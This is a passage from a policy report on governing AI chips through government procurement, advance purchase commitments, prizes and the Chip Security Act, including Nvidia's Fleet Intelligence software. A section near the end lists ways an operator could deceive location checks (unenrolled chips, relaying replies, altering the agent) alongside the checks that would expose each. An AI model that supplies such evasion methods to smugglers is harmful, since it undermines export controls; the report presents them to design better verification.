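A neighbouring provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), also concerns only ordinary security. It requires a cybersecurity policy against threats such as model theft and malicious prompts. A third provision excludes suppliers by nationality. WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may use AI from DeepSeek or other companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Officials can enforce that rule by checking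 a list of names, but they would need a laboratory to enforce a rule about what a chip can do.

The drafts for fiscal 2027 showed little change. Section titles in a House Armed Services Committee draft cover AI incident reporting and faster deployment of AI models. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists a provision to stop vendors from training commercial models on government data. Basumallik and colleagues also list measures on AI agents and on competition among suppliers. None of these would require a governance feature in the government's own chips. Congressional leaders were settling the final package in early December 2026, and it was expected to include the Chip Security Act. But according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that provision concerns chips sent abroad.

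### Public land and public supercomputers

Governments can also set conditions for companies that use their land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, with security conditions, but President Trump revoked the order that July. The US Army has since offered land at nine bases to commercial developers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that the Army also wants developers to build power plants and will not consider proposals for a data centre alone. The reported conditions do not cover chips. This may be a missed opportunity, since the leases are long and operators will replace their chips several times during them. A clause that applied only to future generations of chips would give chipmakers time to prepare.

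No published condition for EU or British public supercomputers appears to require a governance feature. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partners, can restrict suppliers on security grounds, but those restrictions cover who sells a machine rather than what its chips can do.

Britain alone would have little leverage. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $218 million, or about 0.25% of the $89 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the three months to July 2026.

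### How much leverage a large order gives

The United States is a bigger customer. The Energy Department is planning Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It announced the machine without a cost or delivery date, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, so the price can only be estimated. Hoodline's *D.C. Power Play* (2026) puts an H100-class card at $30,000 to $40,000, but that is a rough figure for an older chip, and complete Blackwell systems cost considerably more.

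The table compares such a cluster with two larger spending plans. The annual column assumes Nvidia earns $89 billion in each of four quarters.

| Purchase | Value | Share of one quarter's revenue | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 | $3 billion | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 | $4 billion | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Chips for US intelligence agencies | Up to $9 billion | 10% | 2.5% |
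| Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" | Up to $29.5 billion | 33% | 8.3% |

The last two rows are upper limits, because much of the money would go on buildings, power and cooling. Ynet's *Not tanks or jets* describes the intelligence purchase as a classified request that the White House had approved but Congress had not yet funded. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned data centres and GPUs. The plan would replace scattered purchases with central ones, and a Pentagon official said it would "maximize federal buying power". One large buyer can negotiate a special clause more easily than dozens of small ones.

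The Arsenal may never reach that size. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the overall approach "risky and uncoordinated". Senators proposed moving some of the defence money into the regular budget, but the programmes MeriTalk names are mostly missiles, drones and satellites.

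The chip order for even a single cluster could cover the engineering costs. Adequate hardware security would cost $30 million to $80 million, as calculated earlier. If Nvidia spread that over 100,000 chips, each would cost $300 to $800 more, an increase of roughly 1% to 3%. Firmware for location verification, at under $1 million, would add less than $10 a chip.

The government can pay a chipmaker to do this work, but the chipmaker can turn down the order and, in a shortage, sell the same chips to somebody else. The government's leverage is then only what it pays above the next customer's price. Hoodline reports that officials regard scarce chips and slow construction as the real bottleneck. Agencies that urgently need computing power may also give up their own conditions. Ynet reports that the hardware shortage led the White House to grant a waiver letting the NSA keep using an Anthropic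 model after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat.

A premium could still change the decision. In the invented example from the 2024 argument, a company would invest in a governance feature only if it put the probability of a mandate above 35%. If the government paid an extra $1,000 for each of 100,000 chips, B would rise by $100 million and the break-even probability would fall to 10%. If the company could also confine the feature to government chips, it would lose no foreign customers and would invest even if it thought a mandate impossible. But the feature would then not spread to other chips, so the cheapest way to get a chipmaker's agreement is also the one that does least for export control.

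### What a contract can specify

A purchasing officer has to be able to accept or reject what the vendor delivers. FIPS 140 makes that easy for encryption, because the officer only has to look for a validation certificate. Location verification has no such certificate, so an agency could order the feature but would have no good way to tell a secure version from a weak one. The agency could pay the vendor to develop and test a new design, but that would in effect be research funding.

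Government buyers also want some features more than others. The Pentagon is already paying for GUARD, the security module for GPUs, so it might well order tamper-resistant hardware for machines that an enemy could capture. An agency that rents computing power could use workload attestation to confirm that the provider ran the right software. Agencies would not want offline licensing unless they controlled the licences, because their computers would slow down if someone else let a licence expire. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would raise the same worry about outside control.

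Location verification is poorly suited to some government machines. The Pentagon plans to house the AI Arsenal in facilities approved for highly classified intelligence, where the chips probably won't be allowed to exchange messages with outside servers. The government would have to put landmark servers on its own secure network. A civilian machine such as Solstice would probably be an easier place to start.

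### Testing on machines that nobody will steal

Government computers are among the least likely to end up in China, because guards protect the buildings, officials keep inventories, and the owner is the government that wants to enforce the export rules. Governance features on these machines would seem wasted if the aim is to stop smuggling.

Government chips would still be useful for testing location checks. Because the agency knows exactly where its chips are, every failed check must be a false alarm or a fault. If 100,000 chips each ran one check a day and 0.1% of checks failed, the operators would have 100 false alarms a day and 3,000 after a month, enough to trace and correct the causes. Legislators would also learn what to expect from a mandate, since 5 million chips with the same error rate would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. The operators would learn whether the firmware crashes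 machines or slows them down, which is what commercial customers most want to know.

However, a cluster on a single site would give overly favourable results. Its chips share a building and an internet connection, so the results would be of little use for predicting performance at a data centre in Malaysia with slower and less direct links. The government could get better data by spreading the same purchase over several sites, including some abroad. The agency would also have to lend some machines to professional attackers to learn about resistance to cheating. A thousand GPUs would be 1% of the cluster and worth $30 million to $40 million, far more hardware than any charity could offer.

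Procurement rules can also affect machines the government does not use. The defence act for fiscal 2019 barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. A second part of the ban, which took effect in 2020, stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used such equipment anywhere in their business. Congress could likewise require any cloud company that sells to the government to use governed AI chips in all its data centres, including those overseas. The largest American cloud companies would have a strong reason to comply, and they buy far more chips than the government does. The requirement would not affect many smugglers, though, because a shell company like the one in CNAS's Malaysian case has no federal contract to lose.

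## Advance commitments to buy governed chips

An advance market commitment suits products that nobody can supply yet, whereas procurement rules work best when vendors already know how to supply what the government wants. A sponsor, usually a government or a foundation, publishes a specification and makes a legally binding promise to buy products that meet it, or to top up the price that other customers pay. Companies then develop the product at their own expense, and the sponsor pays nothing if none of them succeeds.

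No government, AI laboratory or cloud company appears to have committed in advance to buy governed chips. The nearest proposals, from CNAS and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, would reward chipmakers with export access instead. The evidence on advance commitments therefore comes from vaccines, carbon removal and, most recently, British purchases of ordinary AI chips.

### Why the promise has to come first

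In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder model a donor who negotiates with a vaccine supplier on behalf of a poor country. By then the supplier has paid for its research and factories and can't get that money back, so it will accept a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that foresees this will invest too little, or nothing at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and promising a price in advance solves it.

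Once a chipmaker has built a working governance feature, Congress can require it without paying the company anything. A contract signed before the feature is built could guarantee payment whether or not a mandate followed.

The best design depends on how close the product is to market. When the product is far from market, as a malaria vaccine was when economists first proposed these commitments, the sponsor is mainly paying for research and knows little about whether the product will work. When it is close, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) argue in *Advance Market Commitments*, the main difficulty is getting companies to build enough production capacity. By then the sponsor can see that the product works, but only the company knows what it costs to make.

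Among governance features, FlexHEG is far from ready, while location verification is close. If a sponsor paid a fixed sum for each governed chip until the money ran out, a dominant supplier could collect the whole fund on one small batch and then stop. Kremer and colleagues identify the same weakness in a fixed subsidy per vaccine dose and recommend tying the money to production capacity. For chips, the equivalent of capacity is the share of a company's output that carries the feature. A chipmaker that promised to put the feature in 10% of its output would secure 10% of the fund, and it could claim the whole fund only by covering all its output.

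Sponsors of distant products also need to avoid paying for something that passes the test but that nobody wants to use. Vaccine schemes do this by having the countries that receive the doses pay part of the price. A sponsor of governed chips could get the same protection by paying only the premium and leaving data-centre operators to pay the normal price, which they wouldn't do for a slow or unreliable chip.

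### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The vaccines these countries needed were already close to ready. Rich countries had a vaccine against the strains common there, and vaccines against the strains found in poorer countries were in late-stage trials.

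The vaccine alliance GAVI launched the scheme in 2009. It offered ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose and expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supply X million doses a year secured X/200 of the $1.5 billion, paid as a top-up on its first sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

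The vaccine spread quickly. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had it, and by 2018 it reached nearly half the children it was meant for, a higher share than in countries outside the scheme. The price fell to $2.90, and in 2019 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a reported price of $2. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020.

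It is much harder to say how much of this the commitment caused. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the scheme, concede that they cannot establish when poor countries would have got the vaccine without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI supported over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in GAVI countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, the pneumococcal vaccine would have reached 67 million fewer infants.

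A comparison between two vaccines can't rule out other explanations. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of public reviews of the economists' paper, describes such estimates as "spreadsheet empirics" and says there are obvious next steps for checking how robust they are. The commitment probably got companies to expand production sooner, but the vaccines were already too far along in development in 2007 for the case to show that a promise can bring about an invention.

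Some activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that it would have done far more harm if the companies had refused to take part than if they had been overpaid. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would stay out. This reasoning depends on knowing that a vaccine's benefits far exceed its cost. Nobody has a comparable figure for the value of exposing a smuggled chip with a location check, so officials would find it harder to defend a generous premium.

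### Frontier's promise to buy carbon removal

Companies can make advance commitments too. The encyclopedia entry *Advance market commitment* traces the commitment for carbon removal to a December 2021 essay by Snyder, two other economists and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In April 2022 Stripe launched Frontier, which Ransohoff leads. Frontier promised to buy an initial $925 million of permanent carbon removal between 2022 and 2030.

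Carbon removal was further from the market than the pneumococcal vaccine, so Frontier uses two kinds of contract. It pays some young companies in advance for small amounts of carbon removal, which is close to push funding because Frontier loses the money if they fail. Companies with more mature methods get purchase agreements and earn money only as they deliver. In 2023, Frontier's buyers agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $470 a ton. Because these contracts run for years, Frontier has so far provided better evidence that buyers will sign than that suppliers can deliver.

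Frontier is still an encouraging precedent for governed chips in one respect, since companies volunteered to pay for carbon removal even though it is a public good. But most of Frontier's suppliers are young companies that badly need customers, unlike the leading supplier of AI chips.

### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British government announced £100 million to act as a "first customer" for start-ups that make AI hardware. Lumai, which makes processors that compute with light and could benefit, welcomed the promise in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). Ministers modelled the promise on Britain's COVID vaccine purchases, according to the press report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. They would buy chips for inference, the day-to-day running of trained AI models, if the chips met set performance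 standards. In the notes to its announcement, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the government said the launch was "subject to due diligence".

The government raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026, in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The money is part of the budget for a £750 million public supercomputer. A leading Nvidia GPU costs roughly £30,000, so £150 million would buy about 5,000 chips at that price, slightly fewer than Isambard-AI has. The new chips should start running in early 2028, according to the government's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine.

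The UK government's plan includes what is, on paper, a true advance market commitment. The plan's press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, defines the term as a binding commitment based on technical specifications agreed in advance. But the published requirement is only that the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. A developer would need to know which benchmark and date that refers to, because Nvidia's products will have improved by 2028.

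None of the published terms requires location verification, offline licensing, workload attestation or a tamper-resistant enclosure. The security standards in the notice to hosts cover matters such as access control, monitoring and staff training at the site. A separate £18 million programme will fund research on hardware security, including memory security.

The government planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026 but does not appear to have announced any by early December, a year after ministers made the commitment. The two winners it named on 2 December belong to a separate £180 million scheme for AI companies, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

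The delay probably matters little to the strongest candidates. The chip start-up Fractile raised more than £500 million in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. That is over three times the government's £150 million commitment. Such a company may value a demanding first customer more than the revenue. Smaller companies need the money more, but they may have to compete with foreign ones, since Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out that the government hasn't said it will spend the money on British chips.

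Britain will have another chance to ask for a governance feature when it buys specialised chips for the second phase of the supercomputer, due in the 2029–30 financial year. It plans to spend a further £250 million on them. Officials could favour chips with the securely stored key that location verification needs, though some start-ups may not want to include one. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to attract customers who are wary of American enforcement features, and a British company might hope to attract them too.

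### How large the promise would have to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker would spend $200 million to integrate a governance feature and has an even chance of meeting the specification. It would receive the promised premium only half the time, so the premium must total at least $400 million for the company to break even. Spread over 200,000 chips, that is $2,000 each. If C is again the cost, q the probability of success and P the total premium after any extra manufacturing costs, the condition is

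q × P ≥ C

Lost foreign sales raise the figure. Suppose that L, again the loss from customers who buy elsewhere, is $300 million. If those customers leave only once governed chips go on sale, the company bears the loss only if it succeeds. The condition becomes

q × (P − L) ≥ C

If the customers leave only when the project succeeds, the premium must be at least C ÷ q + L, or $700 million. If they leave as soon as the company announces the project, it loses them even if the project fails, so the premium must be at least (C + L) ÷ q, or $1 billion.

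| Invented case | Minimum total premium | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|
| No lost sales | $400 million | $2,000 |
| $300 million lost only if the feature succeeds | $700 million | $3,500 |
| The same, with a 20% risk that the sponsor doesn't pay | $875 million | $4,375 |
| $300 million lost whether or not the feature succeeds | $1 billion | $5,000 |

The risk of non-payment adds $175 million in this example, so the promise has to be binding. A sponsor could remove most of that risk by placing the money with a third party at the start.

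Competition is also expensive. Suppose two companies each have an independent 50% chance of success, there are no lost sales, and they share the premium equally if both succeed. Each can then expect to collect 37.5% of the premium, so it has to rise from $400 million to about $533 million. The chance that at least one company succeeds rises from 50% to 75%. GAVI held back part of its fund for later tenders, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter. Kremer and colleagues warn, though, that rewarding later entrants weakens the incentive to be first when the target is distant.

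A premium of $2,000 to $5,000 would add roughly 5% to 17% to the price of a $30,000 to $40,000 chip. Large buyers could afford that, but donors probably could not, because even $400 million is nearly 100 times the FlexHEG round. Britain's £150 million is worth about $200 million and has to cover the chips themselves.

A sponsor should also avoid paying for something that would happen anyway. In late 2026, a large premium for location verification might only have rewarded companies for preparing to obey the expected law. The sponsor could achieve more by paying for workload attestation, tamper-resistant enclosures or FlexHEG.

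### A supplier that doesn't need the orders

A guaranteed market was valuable to vaccine makers because poor countries had little money to spend. Nvidia already has more demand than it can easily meet, and City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI* mentions the pressure the company faces over supply constraints. A commitment to buy governed chips would therefore give Nvidia an incentive only through the premium paid over the normal price, as with an ordinary government order.

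Even a large premium may not compensate Nvidia for a delay. Its data-centre business earns nearly $1 billion a day. If work on a governance feature delayed a new generation of chips by two weeks, the company might have to postpone up to $14 billion of sales. Most customers would wait or buy older chips. But if 5% of those sales went to rivals, Nvidia would lose almost $700 million in revenue, more than the $400 million premium in the simplest example.

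Nvidia could decline, and the sponsor could not compel it. AMD, Nvidia's main rival among GPU makers, might accept because it has fewer sales to protect. A smaller chipmaker might build a governed chip and collect the premium, but smugglers would keep buying Nvidia's chips. The governed chip would still make a mandate more likely, as any working prototype would.

If Nvidia took part, it would strongly influence the terms. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for specifications that fit their own technology and exclude their rivals' approaches. For governed chips, such lobbying would likely produce a specification that the dominant supplier can meet with software it already has.

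### Writing the test

The contract has to define success in advance. Vaccine sponsors can rely on clinical trials and regulators for this. Anyone can measure whether a governance feature works when the chip's owner cooperates, but showing that it will keep working when the owner attacks it is much harder.

| Feature | What a laboratory can readily test | What it cannot establish with a simple test |
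|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Accuracy and false alarms at known sites | That nobody can steal the chip's key |
| Offline licensing | Whether the chip slows down when its licence expires | That nobody can bypass the licence check |
| Workload attestation | Whether the report matches a known training run | That an owner cannot hide part of a run |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Whether it detects particular drills and probes | That it will detect methods nobody has tried |

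A tester can let one of the renewable licences that CNAS described expire and see within minutes what happens. But a skilled attacker might need a year to find a way around the licence check, and one attacker's failure doesn't show that others would fail.

FlexHEG has the hardest standard to test, because the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* calls for resistance even to tampering by states, and no commercial laboratory can reproduce what an intelligence agency might do. A contract could instead specify a limited attack. For example, ten experts might get 50 chips, $2 million and six months, and the feature would pass if they couldn't extract a key or make the chip sign a false statement. A buyer would then know roughly what level of protection the money had paid for, though that protection would be more useful against smugglers than against a foreign state.

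The sponsor could also spread out the payments so that the company would lose money if somebody broke the feature later. Suppose it pays 40% of the premium on delivery and 20% at the end of each of the next three years, but stops if an attack succeeds. If the chance of a successful attack is 20% a year, the company can expect to receive about 79% of the total. The sponsor would have to raise a $400 million premium to about $506 million for the company to still expect $400 million. The extra cost may be worthwhile, because the delayed payments give the company a reason to maintain the feature after the sale.

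### Prizes for intermediate results

Prizes are also pull funding, but the winner doesn't have to sell anything. A sponsor can reward a working prototype or a successful attack without waiting for Nvidia. Prizes suit attacks especially well, because a sponsor can easily verify that somebody has extracted a key, even though it is hard to prove that nobody can.

The prize has to be large enough to justify the risk of losing. If attacking an enclosure costs a team $500,000 and the prize is $3 million, the team should enter only if it thinks its chance of winning is above one in six. Small university groups may not have $500,000 to risk, so the sponsor might also have to give them grants. If no one claimed the prize within a year, the sponsor could pay it to the enclosure's designers, so that both attackers and designers could win it. A criminal or a government might still offer an attacker more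 than the prize to keep a weakness secret.

Like a grant, though, a prize does little to get the winning design into a product.

### Commitments to smaller suppliers

Start-ups and enclosure makers benefit more from promised orders than Nvidia does, because a signed contract can help them attract investors. Enclosures are the better target for a small sponsor, since a company can fit them to existing servers without changing the chips.

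If an enclosure costs $10 million to develop and has an even chance of passing its test, a sponsor would need to offer $20 million in premiums, or $4,000 on each of 5,000 enclosures. If each enclosure protected a server with eight GPUs, the premium would be $500 a GPU. The $20 million is twice the most that Longview expected to spend on its whole call, but a group of donors could raise it, and they would pay only if the enclosure worked. AI developers that want to protect their model weights could pay the rest of the price, and their use of the enclosures would also show whether the product was practical to cool and repair.

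Kremer and colleagues suggest that politicians launch several commitments together, some for distant targets and some that will bring quick results. A government could combine a modest commitment for enclosures with a much larger one for FlexHEG. The larger one would cost little unless somebody built a working system. But the minister who signed it might be out of office by the time that happened, while companies with products almost ready would be lobbying for the money now.

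### Pooled orders from cloud companies

A group of large cloud companies would have the best chance of persuading a dominant supplier. Nvidia could refuse one government's order, but it would find it much harder to refuse several of its biggest customers at once. These companies also buy so many chips that the premium on each could be small. If the group bought 2 million chips, a premium of $200 a chip would provide the $400 million in the simplest example. Adding $300 million to cover foreign sales lost after a successful launch would raise the premium to $350 a chip, or about 1% of the price.

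Cloud companies have some reasons to do this, as Google and Microsoft did with Caliptra, because they could sell better protection for model weights to their customers. They have less reason to pay for licences or updates that other people control, so a pooled commitment is most plausible for tamper resistance and workload attestation.

Competing companies that buy together would also need legal advice on competition law, especially if they agreed to reject chips without the feature. A government could reduce the legal risk by organising the purchase and letting any buyer join. The contract should require the chipmaker to include the feature in its whole product range, because otherwise smugglers could buy the ordinary version from resellers.

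## Chipmaker and investor spending as a US mandate approached, 2025 to 2026

By December 2025 Nvidia had paid to develop software that can report where its chips are, although nobody has promised to buy governed chips. Meanwhile, a bill to require such checks on exported AI chips was advancing in Congress. The bill may have caused the spending, but Nvidia also had commercial reasons, and by late 2026 it was under intense political pressure over smuggling.

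### From an optional tool to a condition of business

In early May 2025, a member of Congress was planning a bill to verify the location of AI chips after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May. A week later, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports.

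Seven months later, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location verification software and been demonstrating it privately. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). In its announcement, Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to manage data centres, and stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part, so the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

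In late 2025 Nvidia was also lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have let US companies buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. If he is right, Nvidia spent at least five times what Avellar and Grunewald estimated location firmware would cost.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. Supporters cited a congressional report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The Justice Department had also charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In May, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available.

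The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text on 28 June. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but it is unclear whether that bill included Huizenga's text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act by 11 November. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

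Nvidia had meanwhile begun to press some customers to enrol in Fleet Intelligence. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gave these companies a reason to enrol even though no law required it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power on its chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they were outside the United States. This would let the Commerce Department's auditors check the chips' identity and location. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia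 also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. On 4 December there was still no mandate, because the final text was unpublished and neither chamber had passed it. But the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century.

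### What Fleet Intelligence measures

To use Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reports power, temperature, memory errors, network links and how busy each GPU is to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. The agent cannot change a machine's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

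Nvidia offers the service free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Customers still have to pay staff to install and maintain the agent, and they have to share data about their machines with Nvidia. Nvidia does not appear to have published its own costs, but they may well be small. Outside estimates for location verification are under $40 million, which is about an hour of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

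The service can also check that a GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks. A pass means a real Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the reply. It does not show what the GPU has been computing, so the check is much narrower than workload attestation.

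These signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of H100s and some older chips can use the monitoring but not the signed checks. This is a serious gap because smugglers have moved many older chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and similar GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025.

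Nvidia has explained the location function least. Press reports in late 2025 described a method based on how long messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the method as about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address. That might identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

Early customers also had to supply some of the location data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* tells operators to assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the software agent made these assignments automatically from version 1.4.1. The notes do not explain how the agent determines its location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia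 had not specified how it would conduct audits.

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia's service and has not been edited since. But if an operator gave the service a false location, the signed report would include it.

### How an operator could cheat

The operator controls the server on which the agent runs, which leaves several ways to deceive an auditor.

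| What the operator does | What Fleet Intelligence would probably show | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never enrols some of the chips | Nothing about those chips | A comparison with Nvidia's sales records |
| Disconnects chips and ships them to China | Machines that have gone offline | A deadline for explanations, followed by a site visit |
| Alters the agent | False readings alongside a genuine GPU signature | Location checks that the GPU itself signs |
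| Moves the GPU but leaves a server behind to relay its replies | A genuine GPU with slower replies | Strictly timed checks from a nearby landmark |
| Rents the chips to a banned customer over the internet | Nothing unusual | Checks on who the customers are |

Disconnecting the chips is the simplest method, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary breakdowns. Suppose operators have enrolled 100,000 GPUs and 5% fail or go out of service each year. If a smuggler removes 200 more, the number of missing chips rises from 5,000 to 5,200. An auditor would need the serial number of every missing chip and evidence of what happened to it. Fleet Intelligence helps a little. Customers can have it remove machines that stay offline too long, but inventory reports still list them.

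A relay takes more skill. The operator could leave a server in Malaysia that forwards each request to a GPU in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres away. The round trip through optical fibre would add at least 25 milliseconds. Timing the GPU's own signature from a landmark near the Malaysian site would reveal the delay, but a daily pass-or-fail check without a strict time limit would not detect it. It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence sets such a limit.

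Location checks cannot detect when someone rents chips that stay where they are permitted to be. The Commerce Department addressed this with separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Nvidia has promised to apply them worldwide.

The software is therefore probably good enough for minimal adversaries, who would not risk a false report. A covert adversary would find it inconvenient but could defeat it without opening a chip. No independent adversarial test of it appears to be public. By Nvidia's count, Fleet Intelligence also covered only slightly more than 100,000 GPUs in November 2026, about as many as the Energy Department plans to install in Solstice alone. The new requirement will raise that number, but a shell company that buys servers from a reseller isn't a neocloud and may never hear of the requirement.

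### How the bill changed

The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), is short and strict. Huizenga's revision, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is longer and gives companies more ways to comply.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion |
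| Ways to comply | Left to the Commerce Department | On-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, pings or other methods |
| Later requirements | Commerce must impose any mechanism it finds appropriate | Commerce may impose them |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Physical changes to chips | Not excluded | Nothing directs Commerce to require them for location verification |
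| Kill switches and geofencing | Not excluded | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| Chips in the United States | Covered only on export | Explicitly exempt |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rules burden US competitiveness |
| Research and incentives | None | Commerce must develop incentives and, where necessary, support research |

Most importantly, the amendment changes what counts as a chip security mechanism. A company could comply by having inspectors visit periodically to count the chips. An American cloud company could instead certify that it has continuous, secure control of its chips abroad. Neither method requires a governance feature, so Congress could pass the act without making anyone build one. Inspections are also vulnerable to deception, since the alleged Super Micro scheme used replica servers to fool inspectors.

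Eastland describes the final measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". That wording sounds more like the amendment than the 2025 bill. She also reports that negotiators made only minimal changes, but only the final text would show which conditions survived.

The amendment's exclusions are limited. It states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the department from requiring one, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact. The clause on physical changes applies only to location verification, so Commerce could still require tamper-resistant hardware at the second stage if it judged that appropriate.

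Both texts limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, which rewards work done before then. A method already shown to work can become part of the first rule, while a better one that arrives six months later may have to wait for the second stage.

If the president signed the amendment's text on 20 December 2026, for example, the timetable would be as follows.

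| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 18 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 20 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 20 December 2028 |
| Requirement based on that assessment, if Commerce wants one | 20 December 2030 |

Commerce would repeat the assessment every year until 2031, and a requirement based on the last one could come as late as December 2033. Few companies would start expensive hardware work in 2027 for a rule that might arrive in 2030 or never. Donors and research agencies would have a useful deadline of summer 2028, because an adversarial test finished by then could influence the first assessment. That assessment must estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat each method on a large scale.

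### Who would pay to comply

Neither text authorises any funding. Unless Congress added money, the Commerce Department would have to use its normal budget to consult companies, write the rules, keep any register of exported chips and assess foreign competitors each year.

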